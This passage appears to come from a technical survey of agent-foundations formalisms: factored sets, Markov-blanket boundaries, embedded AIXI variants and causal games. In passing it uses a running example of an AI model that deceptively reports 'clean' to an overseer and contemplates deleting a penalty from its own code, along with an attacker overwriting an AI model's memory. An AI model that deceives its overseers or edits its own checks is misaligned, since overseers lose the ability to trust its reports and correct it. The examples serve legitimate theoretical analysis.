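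His simplest example has two bits. Suppose the first records whether a machine has a fault and the second whether an alarm sounds. There are four outcomes and three natural yes-or-no variables: Fault, Alarm and Correct, which records whether the alarm matches the fault. Any two of these determine the outcome, so each pair is a factorisation. The only other factorisation is a single variable with four values.

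The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper part of the other's. If the factors are Fault and Correct, Alarm's history contains both, so Fault comes before Alarm. If the factors are instead Alarm and Correct, Alarm comes before Fault.

Data can settle which order is right. Suppose 20% of machines have a fault and the alarm is correct 90% of the time, whether or not there is one. The alarm then sounds 26% of the time. It is correct 69% of the time when it sounds and 97% of the time when it is silent. So Correct is independent of Fault but not of Alarm, and we can infer the order:

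1. Alarm and Correct together determine Fault, so every factor in Fault's history is in Alarm's history or Correct's.
2. Fault and Correct are independent, so we take their histories to have no factor in common. Fault's history must then lie inside Alarm's.
3. By the same argument with Fault and Correct exchanged, Correct's history also lies inside Alarm's.
4. Correct varies, so its history contains at least one factor, and that factor isn't in Fault's history. Alarm's history is therefore larger than Fault's, and Fault comes before Alarm.

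The argument also holds if there are hidden factors. Pearl's method could not find the direction of the arrow between Fault and Alarm from those two variables alone, because either direction fits the data.

Step 2 assumes that the independence comes from how the data arose and isn't a coincidence of the numbers. If half of all machines had faults, the alarm would be correct 90% of the time both when it sounded and when it was silent. Correct would then be independent of Alarm as well as of Fault. By the argument above, the two independences can't both come from how the data arose, and the probabilities don't show which one is the coincidence. Garrabrant also left open whether any algorithm can always decide if a given order follows from a set of independences.

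*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory for variables that are functions of other variables. Suppose a recommender's revenue depends on its users' average opinion, plus some noise. Revenue is then independent of the individual opinions given the average, and independent of the average given the individual opinions. No causal graph over these three variables can represent both independences by d-separation and also show that revenue depends on opinions. The usual remedy is to leave out either the average or the individual opinions, in line with Kenton and colleagues' advice to choose logically independent variables.

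A factored space can represent both. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. When we condition on an event, a variable's history also includes any factors that the event links to those already in it. For instance, if we know that two coins landed the same way up, the history of each coin includes both tosses. The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent for every choice of probabilities that keeps the factors independent. We can also turn any ordinary causal graph into a factored space that preserves its d-separations and the order between ancestors and descendants.

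The AXRP episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) describes the aim as modelling how two chess players' moves depend on their guesses about each other, without taking belief or agency as basic. The theory doesn't assume an agent, but it doesn't yet define one either. A variable's history shows what the variable depends on, but not whether anyone chooses or values it, so histories alone don't determine an agent's boundary or its incentives. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a theory of causality across levels of abstraction may help us understand systems best described by their goals, but they have not developed this idea.

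### Boundaries as Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a probabilistic model from the rest. Once we know the values of those variables, the variables outside the blanket give no more information about the ones inside. Andrew Critch uses this idea to define the boundary of a living system, such as a cell, a person or a country. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* starts with a human and an environment that each influence their own future, and then places a boundary between them.

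Critch divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts: the inside of the system (V), its actions (A), its perceptions (P) and the environment (E). With a perfect boundary, the environment can affect the inside and the actions only through perceptions. He measures departures from this as "infiltration":

$$I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \,\big|\, V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an attacker has a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and tries to write it directly into an AI assistant's memory, which otherwise holds a 0. If the attempt always succeeds, infiltration is 1 bit. If it succeeds one time in ten, infiltration is about 0.05 bits. "Exfiltration" is the opposite leak, from the inside to the environment without passing through actions.

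A system also needs a decision rule, which predicts its next internal state and action from V, A and P alone. If such a rule predicts perfectly, there is no infiltration. For Critch, a living system's decisions maintain its boundary and decision rule.

Crossing a boundary isn't always a violation. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each opens because its own decision rule leads it to, neither has violated the other's boundary. Forcing a membrane open is a violation because it overrides that organism's decision rule.

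Lying is not a violation by this standard. Our assistant's report of "clean" to a trusting overseer was the clearest case of deception under the causal definitions, but its infiltration is zero because the report arrives through the overseer's perceptions and the overseer's decision rule works as usual. Reading an applicant's source code does count as exfiltration, even if the applicant wants the interviewer to read it.

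Infiltration also depends on what is likely to happen rather than what could happen. If the attacker's bit is always 1, learning it reduces no uncertainty, so infiltration falls to zero even though the attacker still overwrites the memory every time. To detect the breach, we need to know what the memory would have held if the attacker's bit had been set to 0. This is a question about an intervention, so this definition of a boundary seems to need a causal model after all.

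Moving objects cause a different problem. Suppose each variable in a model describes one small region of space, and a grasshopper may hop left or right. The regions around the grasshopper depend on which way it hops, so no fixed set of variables is its blanket. Critch's four parts don't have to be regions, so one could be "the state of the grasshopper's skin, wherever it is". But then the modeller has to define what counts as the same grasshopper before and after the hop, and sameness is harder to define for a program that copies or rewrites itself.

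Critch suspects that groups of living systems tend to develop norms of respecting boundaries, because boundaries are easy for very different agents to recognise. That would be a result about incentives, but he presents it as speculation and has not proved it.

### Learners that predict their own actions

AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its own policy is not part of any environment it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most direct remedy, which they call joint AIXI, where the agent predicts its actions in the same way as its observations.

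When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the action, so it reasons much like an evidential decision theorist. It also avoids dividing by zero in the $5 and $10 problem, because its prior gives every finite sequence of actions and observations a positive probability.

However, joint AIXI can fail to learn even an environment that just repeats each action back as the next observation. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the observations so far falls towards zero. The original AIXI always assigns them at least some fixed positive probability.

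Rescaling solves part of the problem. The prior allows for the sequence to stop, so its probabilities for the next bit might be 0.6 and 0.2, which become 0.75 and 0.25 when divided by their sum. The agent's predictions then become accurate in every deterministic environment that joint AIXI considers, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to random environments is an open problem. The failure may never occur in practice, because in the proof an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them.

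Wyeth and Hutter have to allow for an adversary because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour. Earlier researchers removed this mismatch with a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. An agent with such an oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embeddedness, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

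Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the same device for several agents that learn about one another. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole "universes", which contain the agent, its learning process, its surroundings and any other agents. Their main results are:

- If an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, a condition known as a "grain of truth", its predictions converge to the true probabilities.
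- Agents that meet this condition converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others.
- With reflective oracles, agents can meet the condition while considering all computable universes.
- A prior that favours simple universes always implies some mutual information between an agent's policy and its environment, because a universe of similar agents has a shorter description.

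The prisoner's dilemma between copies shows how beliefs about correlation change behaviour. Suppose an agent believes that the other program will make the same move as it does with probability ρ, whichever move that is. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating is worth 2ρ on average, and defecting is worth

$$\rho\times1+(1-\rho)\times3=3-2\rho$$

So the agent cooperates if ρ is above 3/4. We can compute this incentive, but it depends on a belief that experience may not test, because an agent that always cooperates never finds out whether its copy would have matched a defection.

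These agents can represent some changes to themselves. If our assistant considered deleting the penalty from its code, it could predict that its later reports would all be "clean". But the formalism still separates actions from observations at every step, and the observations include rewards. A copy of the assistant on another server acts through a different channel, so it counts as part of the environment even though its behaviour is evidence about the original.

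Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, so the rest of the computation can overwrite it. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

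### Extension or replacement

| | What the modeller supplies | Can the boundary move? | Computable results about incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal games** | variables and payoffs, plus decisions and owners unless experiments reveal them | only if the modeller adds nodes or redraws the graph | graphical tests and equilibria, with software |
| **Cartesian frames** | possible worlds and freely available options | yes, by externalising and internalising | only which options are always worse, if worlds have utilities |
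| **Factored space models** | outcomes, with a factorisation or data on independence | there is no boundary | none |
| **Markov-blanket boundaries** | a division of the world into four parts | only if the division follows the system | none proved |
| **Embedded universal agents** | channels for actions and observations, rewards and a prior | the policy can change, but the channels can't | best responses and equilibria, but the universal agents are idealised |

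The last column gives the reason to extend causal games. Researchers can already apply the graphical tests and PyCID to the design of an ordinary system, and none of the alternatives has tools that can be used this way yet. Some insights from the alternatives may also fit into causal models. For example, the case of the attacker whose bit never varies suggests that a good definition of a boundary would use interventions.

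The case for replacing causal games rests on situations they can't represent properly. A causal game can't treat individual opinions and their exact average as separate variables and still show every independence between them. It also assumes that all the agents know the game, so it can't naturally represent an agent that is uncertain about its own program. Adding nodes doesn't solve either problem, because both come from assumptions about every node or every agent.

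Causal games are the better tool for a system with a known design and a stable boundary, because the alternatives lack the incentive tests and offer little in return. Frames and factored spaces are more useful earlier, when a modeller is deciding which variables to include and where to draw the boundary.

Combining the two approaches would require a rule for how incentives change when the boundary moves. The rule for what agents can ensure isn't enough. If we externalise one of two copies in a prisoner's dilemma, we know exactly which options the other copy has, but not whether it will pursue the total payoff of both copies or only its own.
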